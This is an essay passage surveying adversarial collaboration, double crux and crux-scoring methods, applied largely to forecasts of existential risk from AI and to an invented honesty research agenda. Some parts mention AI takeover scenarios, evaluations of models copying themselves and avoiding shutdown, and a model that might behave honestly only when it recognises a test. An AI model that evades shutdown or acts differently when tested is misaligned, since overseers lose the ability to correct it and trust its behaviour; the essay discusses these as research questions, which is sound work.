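In an adversarial collaboration, the two sides of a dispute have to test their disagreement together, whereas a company can simply reject an outside reviewer's criticism of its argument. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered the method, and researchers have since used it to study memory, politics and consciousness. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried it on the risk of existential catastrophe from AI, meaning human extinction or an equally lasting collapse of humanity's prospects.

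### Kahneman's procedure

According to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, Kahneman was frustrated by debates in which scholars talked past each other and cited only the evidence that suited them. In his alternative, opponents identify exactly where they disagree and agree on what evidence would resolve it. They then work together to gather that evidence and publish the results, whichever side the results favour. Kahneman recommended starting with what the two sides already agree on. They can write up the results in two voices if they don't want to commit to one interpretation. Sometimes they need an arbiter to run the experiment.

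The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark have developed the method further. They want each side to show that it can describe the other's view fairly, and to say in advance which results would move it towards that view. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports advice from people who had taken part in such projects. Participants recommended choosing opponents carefully, finding an arbiter both sides trust, and signing an agreement that works "almost as a contract". Several also wanted to involve junior researchers, who are less committed to either theory.

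Suppose two researchers disagree about the invented honesty agenda. One thinks training teaches the model to report its beliefs, and the other thinks it teaches the model to write whatever labellers approve of. They choose 400 questions that labellers usually get wrong, and keep those for which the model's notes contain the right answer. The first researcher predicts that the model will repeat the labellers' mistake on fewer than 5% of these questions, and the second predicts more than 40%. They agree that a rate above 25% would count against the first view and a rate below 10% would count against the second. They ask a colleague with no stake in the dispute to run the test.

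Just writing this down shows that the test works only if the model's notes are a reasonable guide to what it believes, a premise the two researchers may never have discussed.

### A contest between two theories of consciousness

The best-known recent example is from neuroscience and concerns two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important in this. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and places it mainly towards the back of the brain.

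*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that supporters of both theories helped to design. They agreed beforehand which results would count as a pass or a failure, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. The teams showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity in three ways so that nobody could easily blame a failed prediction on the equipment.

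The workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image appeared and another when it vanished. The researchers found the first burst but generally not the second. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized for as long as someone saw the image, but they didn't. Each theory also had some successes. For example, activity at the back of the brain lasted about as long as the image, as integrated information theory predicted.

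According to Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work*, Kahneman advised the team early on not to expect the results to change anyone's mind, even if they clearly favoured one theory. He seems to have been right. The published article gives the neutral team's interpretation, followed by a separate response from each camp, and leaves readers to decide. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that supporters of the workspace theory have since published their own interpretation of the data.

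Ferrante and colleagues foresaw one way for both theories to survive. The experiment tested claims about where and when brain activity occurs, so a theorist could revise those claims and keep the theory's mathematical core. This is the Duhem-Quine problem again, but the revision is easier to see because the theorists had committed themselves in advance.

When the first results came out in 2023, the neuroscientist Christof Koch conceded that he had lost a bet with the philosopher David Chalmers. Koch had bet that researchers would by then have identified the brain activity responsible for consciousness. He didn't admit that either theory was wrong, and he called the outcome "a victory for science". Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reported that other researchers disagreed, some because they thought the experiment hadn't meaningfully tested the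 differences between the theories.

That criticism applies to the method more widely, because both sides have to accept the test. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another collaboration on consciousness, warns that searching for an experiment on which every theory makes a prediction can end in a compromise about something peripheral. Alignment researchers could easily make the same mistake. Two people who disagree about superhuman AI can agree on an experiment with today's models, but each may privately think the result has little to do with their dispute.

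### How often participants change their minds

Isch and colleagues surveyed or interviewed 29 people from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. No one said the results had favoured the other side. Five people thought their opponents should have changed their minds more than they did.

Some of those answers are probably motivated reasoning. But many of the projects found that each side was right under different conditions, so neither had much reason to concede. In *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right, Rigidity-of-Extremes, or Symmetry* (Bowes and colleagues, 2025), political psychologists ran two studies with 6,181 people to test whether conservatives, people at both political extremes, or neither group are especially slow to update their beliefs on evidence. They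 concluded in the subtitle that "The Answer Depends on the Question".

The survey is more encouraging about finding hidden assumptions. One participant learned that their own team's choice in analysing data had partly caused a dramatic conflict with an existing model. Another said that having to justify every choice reveals the ones that look arbitrary to the other team. Arbiters could see what each team would have done without its opponents, and noticed that the two would often have reached confident but contradictory results. Several people became more sceptical of behavioural science in general after seeing how much a study's conclusions can depend on unstated decisions about its design.

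Everyone in the survey had finished a collaboration or nearly finished one, so people who gave up are missing. Nearly all of the 29 said they would do it again, but that doesn't tell us much about how the method would work for people who can't stand each other. Adversarial collaboration also takes longer than an ordinary project. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* argues that one or two joint experiments won't resolve a debate that has lasted a decade or more, and that a proper programme needs substantial funding.

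### Sceptics and worried experts on AI risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Specialists were much more pessimistic about AI than superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the arguments for AI risk, while others suspected that the specialists spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

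The Institute's next study, in April and May 2023, gave a smaller group more time. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published it in December 2025 with a second study. The team recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the team expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%.

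The sceptics began with a set of readings on AI risk. For eight weeks, the two groups then argued on a private forum, where moderators stepped in when a discussion became hostile. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other group, and each tried to summarize the other's position. These were their forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100:

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
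|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |

The gap between the two groups' median forecasts shrank by about a fifth, but the discussions seem to account for very little of that. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that didn't count as one, which isn't clearly a more optimistic view. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and the sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and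 four lowered them, and the group's mean fell while its median rose. At the end, every sceptic's forecast was still lower than every concerned participant's.

If the median participant's hours were typical, the 22 participants spent around 1,200 hours in total, compared with about 12 for a pre-mortem by a team of six.

### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four hypotheses about why the groups disagreed. The first was that they hadn't engaged enough or didn't understand each other. The researchers found moderate evidence against this, mainly because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. But the concerned participants had only about four hours a week for the project. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary also noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's position left out the first point in that group's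 own account, which was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The omission is important because someone who holds that view will see catastrophe as the default, while someone who thinks catastrophe requires many things to go wrong will see survival as the default.

The second hypothesis, that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030, explained very little of the disagreement. Learning the answer to even one of the best short-term questions they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

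The third hypothesis, that the groups had different longer-term expectations, explained much more. Both groups thought that AI would very probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (the medians were 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). They also gave similar chances, 30% for sceptics and 40% for the concerned group, of a terrible outcome within a thousand years, which included extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. They disagreed mostly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450.

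"Sceptic" is a somewhat misleading name for people who give AI a 30% chance of ruining human life eventually. Several of them objected to it, and one said that a 1% risk was high. But the convergence is also partly due to the question, which covers many more outcomes and more than ten times as many years. When the researchers kept the 2100 deadline and changed only the outcome, to the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

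The fourth hypothesis was that the groups had different worldviews, and here the study did reveal hidden assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group assumed that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, as the arrival of humans was to large mammals on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. A research agenda could depend on any of these premises without mentioning it, since none is specifically about AI.

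One reader of the summary suggested that worried people use long arguments because they are predicting a break with the past, while sceptics can point out that nothing of the kind has ever happened. Another replied that this may explain the long arguments but doesn't make them more reliable, and that experts had failed to persuade a group selected for good judgement who had little to lose by changing their minds. I give that failure some weight, but less than this reader did, because the superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that usually resolve within a year or two. In a later report on the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the superforecasters and the experts had been about equally accurate on near-term questions.

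### Objections to the study's design

Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, suggested the first concerned participants, and the researchers then searched more widely. They chose people on both sides partly for their ability to explain their views and work well with others. This was sensible for a study of arguments, but it means we can't use the results to estimate how AI researchers in general would respond to a good sceptic. Choosing people who disagreed strongly also left out everyone in the middle, who might have been easier to persuade. And with 11 people in each group, one or two people changing their minds could have moved a group's median noticeably.

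The definitions also caused trouble. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below a million for at least a million years. A future in which AI rules over several billion people forever wouldn't count. The researchers acknowledged that their definition of "AI takeover" might not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. Several other definitions confused a reader on LessWrong, who pointed out that one criterion for a dangerous capability was much harder to meet than the rest, since by human standards it would take a team of engineers. Forecasters who give different numbers for such a question may just be interpreting it differently.

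### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

In November 2025, two groups with very different expectations about AI published a joint article in the magazine Asterisk. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, brought the two groups together and wrote the first draft.

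The article began with a failure. At a workshop in July 2025, some of the authors spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, couldn't find any. The Institute's study had reached a similar result with different people and a more formal method. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* therefore lists eleven claims that all the authors accept. The main ones are:

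- AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them. If strong AGI arrives within a decade, things won't be normal.
- AI systems may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but may still be unreliable at simple tasks such as booking a flight at the end of 2029.
- Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029.
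- AI will be at least as important as the internet, and its spread through the economy is generally good.
- Nobody has solved alignment, and today's systems shouldn't control anything critical.
- Developers should be more open about safety, with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and governments need more expertise.
- A secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI out of public view, would be dangerous.

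A little over a year later, we can check some of these forecasts. The one about benchmarks looks right so far, since the leading models have largely solved many of the tests that were hard in 2025. Both groups also expected a gap between benchmark scores and useful work, which remains but seems to be closing quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

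It's too early to judge the claim about simple tasks. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its Dots agents, which can browse the web and make purchases, to people paying $20 a month. That makes such agents widely available, but the claim was about reliability.

The article's prediction that in early 2029 AI systems would still be unable to "independently discover new science" has aged badly. A mathematician guided Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a defender of the prediction could say it wasn't independent. That defence is harder to make for the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. According to The Quantum Insider in November 2026, a startup's AI research system found the proof on the third day of a run. People still chose the problem, and mathematics isn't a laboratory science, but I doubt that many readers in 2025 would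 have taken the prediction to allow for this. The result also counts against the article's claim that AI won't work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI.

The agreement about 2029 probably no longer holds either. In the joint article, the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Anyone at the upper end of that range no longer thinks strong AGI will "probably" arrive later than 2029.

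The claim about alignment has unfortunately held up. In September 2026, for example, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model after it fell short in alignment tests.

The article is closer to Kahneman's first step, finding out what the two sides agree on, than to a full adversarial collaboration, because the authors didn't agree on a test or say what would change their minds. Some of the agreement also depends on careful wording. Everyone can accept that AI is normal before strong AGI and not normal after it, mostly because of how strong AGI is defined. Kapoor and Narayanan think that nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory and that it would need a long period of real-world feedback. The other three authors think it could follow quickly once AI automates AI research. The shared claim is true on both views, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

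### RAND's common ground

Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, try to do something similar for strategy. They argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI: a way for people to coexist with AI while keeping meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to make building that coexistence possible. Each depends on the other. They hope this framing will turn a polarized argument into work on specific plans.

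Yuan (2026) introduces a Chinese translation of the RAND report and highlights its claim that the United States and China both want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed." The claim seems plausible, and it is encouraging that a Chinese university thought the argument worth translating. But the report is an analysis of other people's debates, and nobody from the opposing camps had to sign it.

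The joint article's common ground is not fully shared either. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* team says it may eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI systems, once researchers have rigorously shown that the systems are aligned or under adequate control. Axios reported in November 2026 that some Anthropic employees think humanity should in many cases give AI such power. These employees might still say that people would keep "meaningful" control, so the word may hide the disagreement that the report is meant to get past.

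### Premises that both sides hold

Adversarial collaboration is good at exposing the premises that divide people, such as the sceptics' belief that the world changes slowly, but the participants mostly keep these beliefs. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* reasonably points out that this may not matter much, because other people can read the results and change their views. Someone starting a research agenda is freer to change their mind than someone who has defended one for ten years.

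The method is much worse at finding premises that both sides share, as we would expect, since it starts from a disagreement. In the Institute's study, both groups were about 90% confident that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. That forecast may well be right, and progress since 2023 supports it. But the participants spent the eight weeks looking for the sources of their disagreement, so they had no reason to examine a forecast they agreed on.

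Something similar may have happened in the consciousness experiment. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the experiment's more important lesson is about the measurements, not the theories. Both camps had accepted a design that looked for the contents of experience in recordings of brain activity. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged that a critic might say they had tracked image processing in the brain rather than consciousness. Such a critic would have objected to the design, but only people who already accepted its basic approach had to approve it.

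One participant in Isch and colleagues' survey complained that the method encourages the idea that an argument has only two sides. Organizers could invite a third person who rejects something the first two both accept. For the honesty dispute, this could be a philosopher who denies that language models have beliefs and would ask why anyone treats the model's notes as a record of its beliefs.

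## Crux mapping and the questions that would change minds

Opponents can take months or years to design a joint experiment, but they can look for their cruxes much faster, sometimes in a single conversation, and try to resolve them later. Researchers have mapped the cruxes in alignment research and devised formulas to estimate how much each one matters.

### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning at workshops, developed a conversational method called double crux. Suppose one person believes a claim, A, and another denies it. They look for a second claim, B, that they also disagree about and that both of their views on A depend on. The first person would give up A if B turned out to be false, and the second would accept A if B turned out to be true. In CFAR's example, two people disagree about whether school pupils should wear uniforms. B might be the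 claim that uniforms soften class distinctions because pupils can no longer judge each other by their clothes.

CFAR's procedure has five steps, which two researchers who disagree about the invented honesty agenda could follow like this:

1. They find a disagreement. One thinks operators can rely on the trained model about things they can't check, and the other doesn't.
2. They make it specific. Should operators act on the model's statement that a particular long program has no security flaw, without paying an expert to look?
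3. They search for cruxes, alone and then together. Both decide that it depends on whether the model will contradict its labellers when its own notes show they are wrong.
4. They imagine each answer and check their reactions. The second researcher pictures the model passing this test and finds that she still wouldn't trust it, because it might have recognized the test.
5. They repeat the search, starting from her new doubt.

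In this example, the check in step 4 exposed a premise that neither researcher had mentioned: the test can distinguish an honest model from one that behaves honestly only during tests.

CFAR considers finding B a success even if nobody yet knows whether B is true, because the two people now agree on what would settle their disagreement. That seems right when a belief depends on one claim. But CFAR concedes that someone may have about eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough, and then no single answer will change their mind. B must also be something the two people disagree about, so a premise they share can't qualify. Both researchers could go through all five steps without asking whether the model has beliefs.

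In its essay, CFAR reports no test of the method and asks readers to send in anecdotes. In *Double Crux*, a later chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien still calls his account preliminary and tentative. A reader of *Double crux*, the essay's copy on LessWrong, suspected that the crux itself might not help much, and that the method may work mainly because it gives people something to do besides trying to win. Nobody seems to have run a trial that could show whether the crux itself helps.

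The closest evidence comes from the study of AI risk by Rosenberg and colleagues, in which sceptics and worried experts looked for cruxes in about 35 moderated calls. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, but the two camps stayed far apart, even though most participants on both sides said they were satisfied with the other group. The calls were meant to produce good questions rather than agreement, so they didn't test double crux. The result is still relevant because CFAR had named existential risk as a subject on which double crux had huge potential.

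### The 2019 map of alignment hypotheses

Cottier and Shah (2019), in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, tried to map the cruxes of the field. Their diagram has boxes for disputed hypotheses, with arrows from each box to the scenarios and research approaches that each answer favours. The arrows represent evidence, not strict logical implication.

One box in the diagram, for example, contains the question of whether the first AGI will be best understood as a single agent with open-ended goals. People who answer yes have more reason to expect a catastrophic failure that nobody can recognize in advance, and so to want something close to a proof that the system is aligned. People who expect something more like Drexler's collection of services can hope to correct mistakes as they go. Another box contains the question of whether current machine learning techniques will scale to human-level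 AI, which matters to anyone whose agenda consists of experiments on those techniques. Researchers can use the diagram to trace their agenda back to the disputed premises it depends on.

It is much less useful for finding premises that nobody disputes, because Cottier and Shah deliberately left those out. They list four examples of premises that were important but "apparently uncontroversial" among AI safety researchers:

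- A highly intelligent system could have almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis).
- Human values are complex.
- A system that optimizes hard for an imperfect measure of what people want will tend to find the cases where the measure is wrong (Goodhart's curse).
- People will deploy AI where a failure could be catastrophic.

The disputes on the map depend on these premises. Most would matter much less, for example, if nobody used AI where a failure could be catastrophic. At least one premise was also less settled than it looked. Within four years, Barnett and MIRI's researchers were arguing about how much the complexity of human values still mattered. Someone searching the 2019 diagram for weak points in the field's thinking would have missed that one.

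Cottier and Shah did list the four premises, though, and someone looking for shared assumptions could start there. The diagram also includes an idea they call commonly held, that a sufficiently capable AI will converge on rational, goal-directed behaviour. They could include it because another researcher, David Krueger, had recently named it. So a map can include a shared premise once a critic has pointed it out.

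A reader also noticed that the diagram covers technical accidents but not misuse or the question of whether AI researchers will be careful by default. The diagram's arrows can also rest on hidden assumptions. When another reader asked about an arrow from agent-like AI to people being economically outcompeted, one of the diagram's makers replied that after a few months he could no longer be certain why it was there, because he hadn't written down the reason in detail.

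### From a diagram to a model

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project set out to turn the 2019 diagram into a working model. David Manheim and his colleagues introduced it in a series of eight posts, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021). The new map is much larger and begins with general beliefs about intelligence and analogies such as human evolution. It then covers routes to advanced AI, the speed of progress and the effects of safety research, and ends with several kinds of catastrophe.

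The team planned to ask experts for the probabilities that connect these parts. A computer could then simulate the future many times and count how often each catastrophe occurred. Users could replace any probability with their own and see how much the result changed. This would have shown whether a disputed premise mattered to the result, which a diagram alone can't show.

The probabilities are hard to collect. If a yes-or-no hypothesis in this type of model depends on k others, an expert has to give a probability for each combination of answers, or 2ᵏ in all. Five inputs require 32, and few people have 32 separate opinions about a question such as whether an AI would design its own successor. The project also faced practical obstacles, since its original funding lasted a year, many of its members were volunteers, and editing the full model required expensive software.

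*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the summary report, describes an initial version of the software that "can incorporate probability estimates". The team doesn't seem to have published a finished model filled in with experts' answers. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a thesis that tries to automate MTAIR, a demonstration of the software included one existing estimate of AI risk, by Joseph Carlsmith. The project therefore produced a more detailed map, but not the calculations that were meant to make it useful for decisions.

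### How to score a crux

The Forecasting Research Institute took a simpler approach and scored one crux at a time. Suppose someone puts the risk of a catastrophe at 10%. They think a certain event has a 20% chance of happening, and that the risk would be 30% if it happened and 5% if it didn't. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Their estimate has a 20% chance of rising by 20 points and an 80% chance of falling by 5, so the expected size of the shift is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points.

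Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic version of this idea, the value of information (VOI). If U is the catastrophe and c is the event, then

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U | not c), P(U))

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two forecasts are:

KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With logarithms to base 10, the example gives 0.2 × 0.0667 + 0.8 × 0.0073 = 0.019. That number is hard to interpret alone, so the researchers divide it by the maximum possible value, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Here the maximum is 0.141, so the crux scores about 14% of it. A crux that would leave the estimate unchanged scores zero. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which contains the study's data, includes a sceptic who put the risk at 3% whether or not AI contributed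 to severe cyberattacks.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. The raw score still gives the second change about nine times as much weight, and the first counts for more only after the score is divided by its maximum. The resulting percentages are also lower than they would be on a simpler scale, such as the expected shift in percentage points. In the example, the crux would shift the estimate by an expected 8 points and learning the truth about the catastrophe would shift it by 18, so on that scale the crux achieves 8/18, or 44%, of the maximum.

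The value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much an answer would be expected to reduce the disagreement between two people, a and b. Their disagreement is the divergence between their forecasts, added up in both directions:

D = KL(P_a(U), P_b(U)) + KL(P_b(U), P_a(U))

VOD = D now − [w × D if c happens + (1 − w) × D if it doesn't]

The weight w is a compromise between their two probabilities for c. The researchers find it by converting each probability to odds, multiplying the odds, taking the square root and converting the result back to a probability. A positive VOD means the two people expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and a negative one means they expect to disagree more.

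### The cruxes of AI risk

The question that would reduce disagreement most was whether METR or a similar group would find, by the end of 2030, that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. One sceptic and one concerned participant, who represent the median pair, show how it works:

| | Sceptic | Concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.2% | 22.9% |
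| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The compromise probability is 22%. If evaluators find the abilities, the gap between the two grows from 22.7 points to about 30, and if they don't, it shrinks to about 19. The second outcome is more likely, so the question should remove 5.35% of the disagreement on the logarithmic scale. In plain points, the expected gap falls from 22.7 to about 21.7. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, apparently because they applied the logarithmic percentage to the gap in points.)

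Both people would become more worried if evaluators found the abilities and less worried if they didn't. This isn't a double crux in CFAR's sense, because neither answer would make them swap positions or meet in the middle. The expected result is slightly more agreement, because the concerned participant's worry has more room to decrease.

The two camps also differed in which questions they most wanted answered. The next table gives the score of the median person in each group, as a percentage of the maximum value of information. All the questions concern events by 2030.

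| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Will three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 0% | 2.43% |
| Will major powers be formally at war for at least a year? | 0% | 2.04% |
| Will evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | 0.90% | 1.35% |
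| Will top superforecasters expect technology capable of causing extinction by 2100? | 0.45% | 0% |
| Will US economic growth average at least 4% a year from 2023? | 0% | 0% |

Each group would learn most from seeing people it already trusts change their minds. In expectation, answering the question about alignment researchers would *widen* the median pair's disagreement by about 10%, because only the concerned participant would react to the answer. An alignment researcher who publishes a new estimate to reassure or alarm sceptics is assuming that sceptics care what alignment researchers think.

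A participant's own best question typically scored higher than the group medians. It scored at least 5.3% of the maximum for half of the concerned participants, and at least 9.5% for half of the sceptics. But the best question often differed between participants, so answering one person's might do little to change another's mind.

The result for economic growth is surprising, because people often treat growth as a sign of how close transformative AI is. Some participants saw no clear connection between growth and catastrophe, and others pointed out that the US economy had grown by 4% a year in the late 1990s without advanced AI. But the most informative question for the concerned group was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would mean more risk, eight thought less, and four thought it would make no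 difference. Some took it as evidence that people could control powerful AI, and others as evidence that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. People who argue about whether AI will cause explosive growth may therefore be leaving out a more important disagreement about what that growth would mean for risk.

### Limits of the scores

Participants spent about ten minutes on most of the questions, and the groups were so small that many of the rankings could be due to chance. The method also assumes that people can predict how they would change their minds. One question was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, which the median sceptic gave a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. The participants' forecasts implied that a yes would barely change their estimates of the risk. As questions like this one resolve, it would be worth asking participants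 whether they reacted as they had predicted.

A more serious problem for finding hidden assumptions is that the value of information depends on the judgement of the people whose assumptions are in question. They judge both how load-bearing a premise is (how far the estimate would move) and how vulnerable it is (how likely the event is). If everyone is nearly certain of a false premise, they will give its failure almost no chance, and the score will be close to zero however much depends on it. Rosenberg and colleagues partly avoid this by also listing "red flags", events that would greatly increase someone's estimate, however unlikely they are. The median sceptic gave only a 0.25% chance to two AI-caused disasters of increasing size by 2030, but would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if the disasters happened. A team could make a similar list for its own agenda, ignoring probabilities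 until the list was finished.

*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* raises the related objection that people who disagree often see the world differently, yet participants in this kind of study all answer questions about how the same list of events would affect the same outcome. Someone who thinks in other terms can answer every question without stating the premise that makes them disagree.

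### Conditional trees

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to get better questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then thought of events that might happen by an early date, such as 2030, and would raise this estimate a lot. They chose the best one, made it more specific and gave a new estimate supposing that it had happened. Repeating this for two later dates produced a short tree of warning signs. The researchers turned the results into 75 precise questions.

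*Context and Theoretical Foundations* reproduces a tree based on the experts' answers. Their average estimate of the risk was 17%. They gave a 37% chance that by 2030 AI systems would cause a serious loss of people's rights or access to services, for instance by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year. They put the risk at 31.6% if that happened and 14.3% if it didn't. Weighted by their likelihood, these two estimates average about 21%, not 17%, because the researchers had combined averages from experts who answered different sets of questions. The tree is more useful for seeing which events worried the experts than for calculating probabilities.

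Eight forecasters then compared some of the interview questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions about events by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Of the 13 interview questions in the full comparison, nine scored higher than all ten popular questions. The best interview question, about AI causing mass deaths followed by an ineffective response, scored 6.3% of the maximum, while the best popular question scored 0.28%.

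The websites are an easy baseline, however, because people there often choose questions that are interesting in themselves rather than ones whose answers would predict extinction. A harder baseline would have been questions the same experts wrote in an hour without a tree.

McCaslin also checked whether the interviews produced anything new, which few studies of these methods do. She compared the experts' ideas about alignment with the websites' questions, scoring each idea from 0 (already covered) to 1 (completely new). The average was 0.67, and ideas about AI developers' attitudes to risk were especially likely to be missing from the websites. But she was the only rater and had conducted nearly half of the interviews.

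The interviews were better at finding warning signs than at finding shared premises. Interviewers asked for events with at least a 10% chance of happening, which excludes the possibility that an assumption the expert felt sure about is false. The sample was also lopsided, since 13 of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction above 10%. The method took a lot of work, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest using language models for part of it.

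### Extracting premises with language models

A language model can process far more arguments than a team of interviewers can. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) applies automated analysis to what leading AI optimists and pessimists said about existential risk, jobs and human relationships on Lex Fridman's podcast. For each topic, the method combines the main arguments on each side, finds where they diverge and identifies the question that the disagreement depends on.

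The disagreements were mainly about causes and predictions, not morals. Truong and colleagues point out that Rosenberg and colleagues' study had suggested much the same after months of work with a small group. This agreement supports the broad conclusion, but it can't show that the method identified each speaker's premises correctly. To check that, someone would have to compare the method's output with the transcripts, ideally without knowing which summaries came from a machine.

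Even a perfect summary of the podcast interviews wouldn't show which premises are cruxes, because a guest might defend a premise at length and keep the same opinion after losing the argument. Truong and colleagues analysed the reasons people gave in public, and they note that these may differ from the reasons behind a speaker's opinion. They also didn't judge whether any premise was true. Rosenberg and colleagues could ask their participants how much an answer would change their minds, but nobody asked the podcast guests that question.

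The thesis on automating MTAIR is more ambitious. Its author wants language models to turn written arguments into networks of probabilities, including premises the writer left unstated. This would address the labour shortage that held MTAIR back. Supplying unstated premises is the use most relevant to hidden assumptions, but also the hardest to check. Readers can't confirm from the text that the writer relied on a premise the model supplied, and several premises may fill the same gap. Asking the writer would help, although a writer who had never noticed the premise might sincerely deny it.

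Numbers also need checking, though this is easier to do. The thesis chapter summarizes Carlsmith's argument as six steps with probabilities of 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%. It gives the overall risk as about 5%, but the product of the six probabilities is 6.4%.

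## Recording predictions before the results are known

Someone who has never noticed a premise may sincerely deny relying on it, but the premise still affects what they expect. If they write down a confident prediction and it fails, something they took for granted was probably wrong, even if nobody had listed it. The written record also stops them from deciding afterwards that they had expected the result. The best example in AI safety is emergent misalignment, a discovery from early 2025 that most researchers seem not to have expected.

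### How a failed prediction exposes a premise

Suppose the team behind the invented honesty agenda trains a model on honest answers about programming and then tests it on medical questions. Before the test, one researcher writes that there is a 6% chance the training will make the model less honest about medicine. She gives no reason, but she is relying on a premise: teaching a model to behave well in one area doesn't make it behave worse in another. Say that she is 90% sure of this, and that the bad result has a 2% chance if the premise is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Then

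P(bad result) = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.058

which is her 6%. If the model does become less honest, Bayes' rule gives the confidence she should have left:
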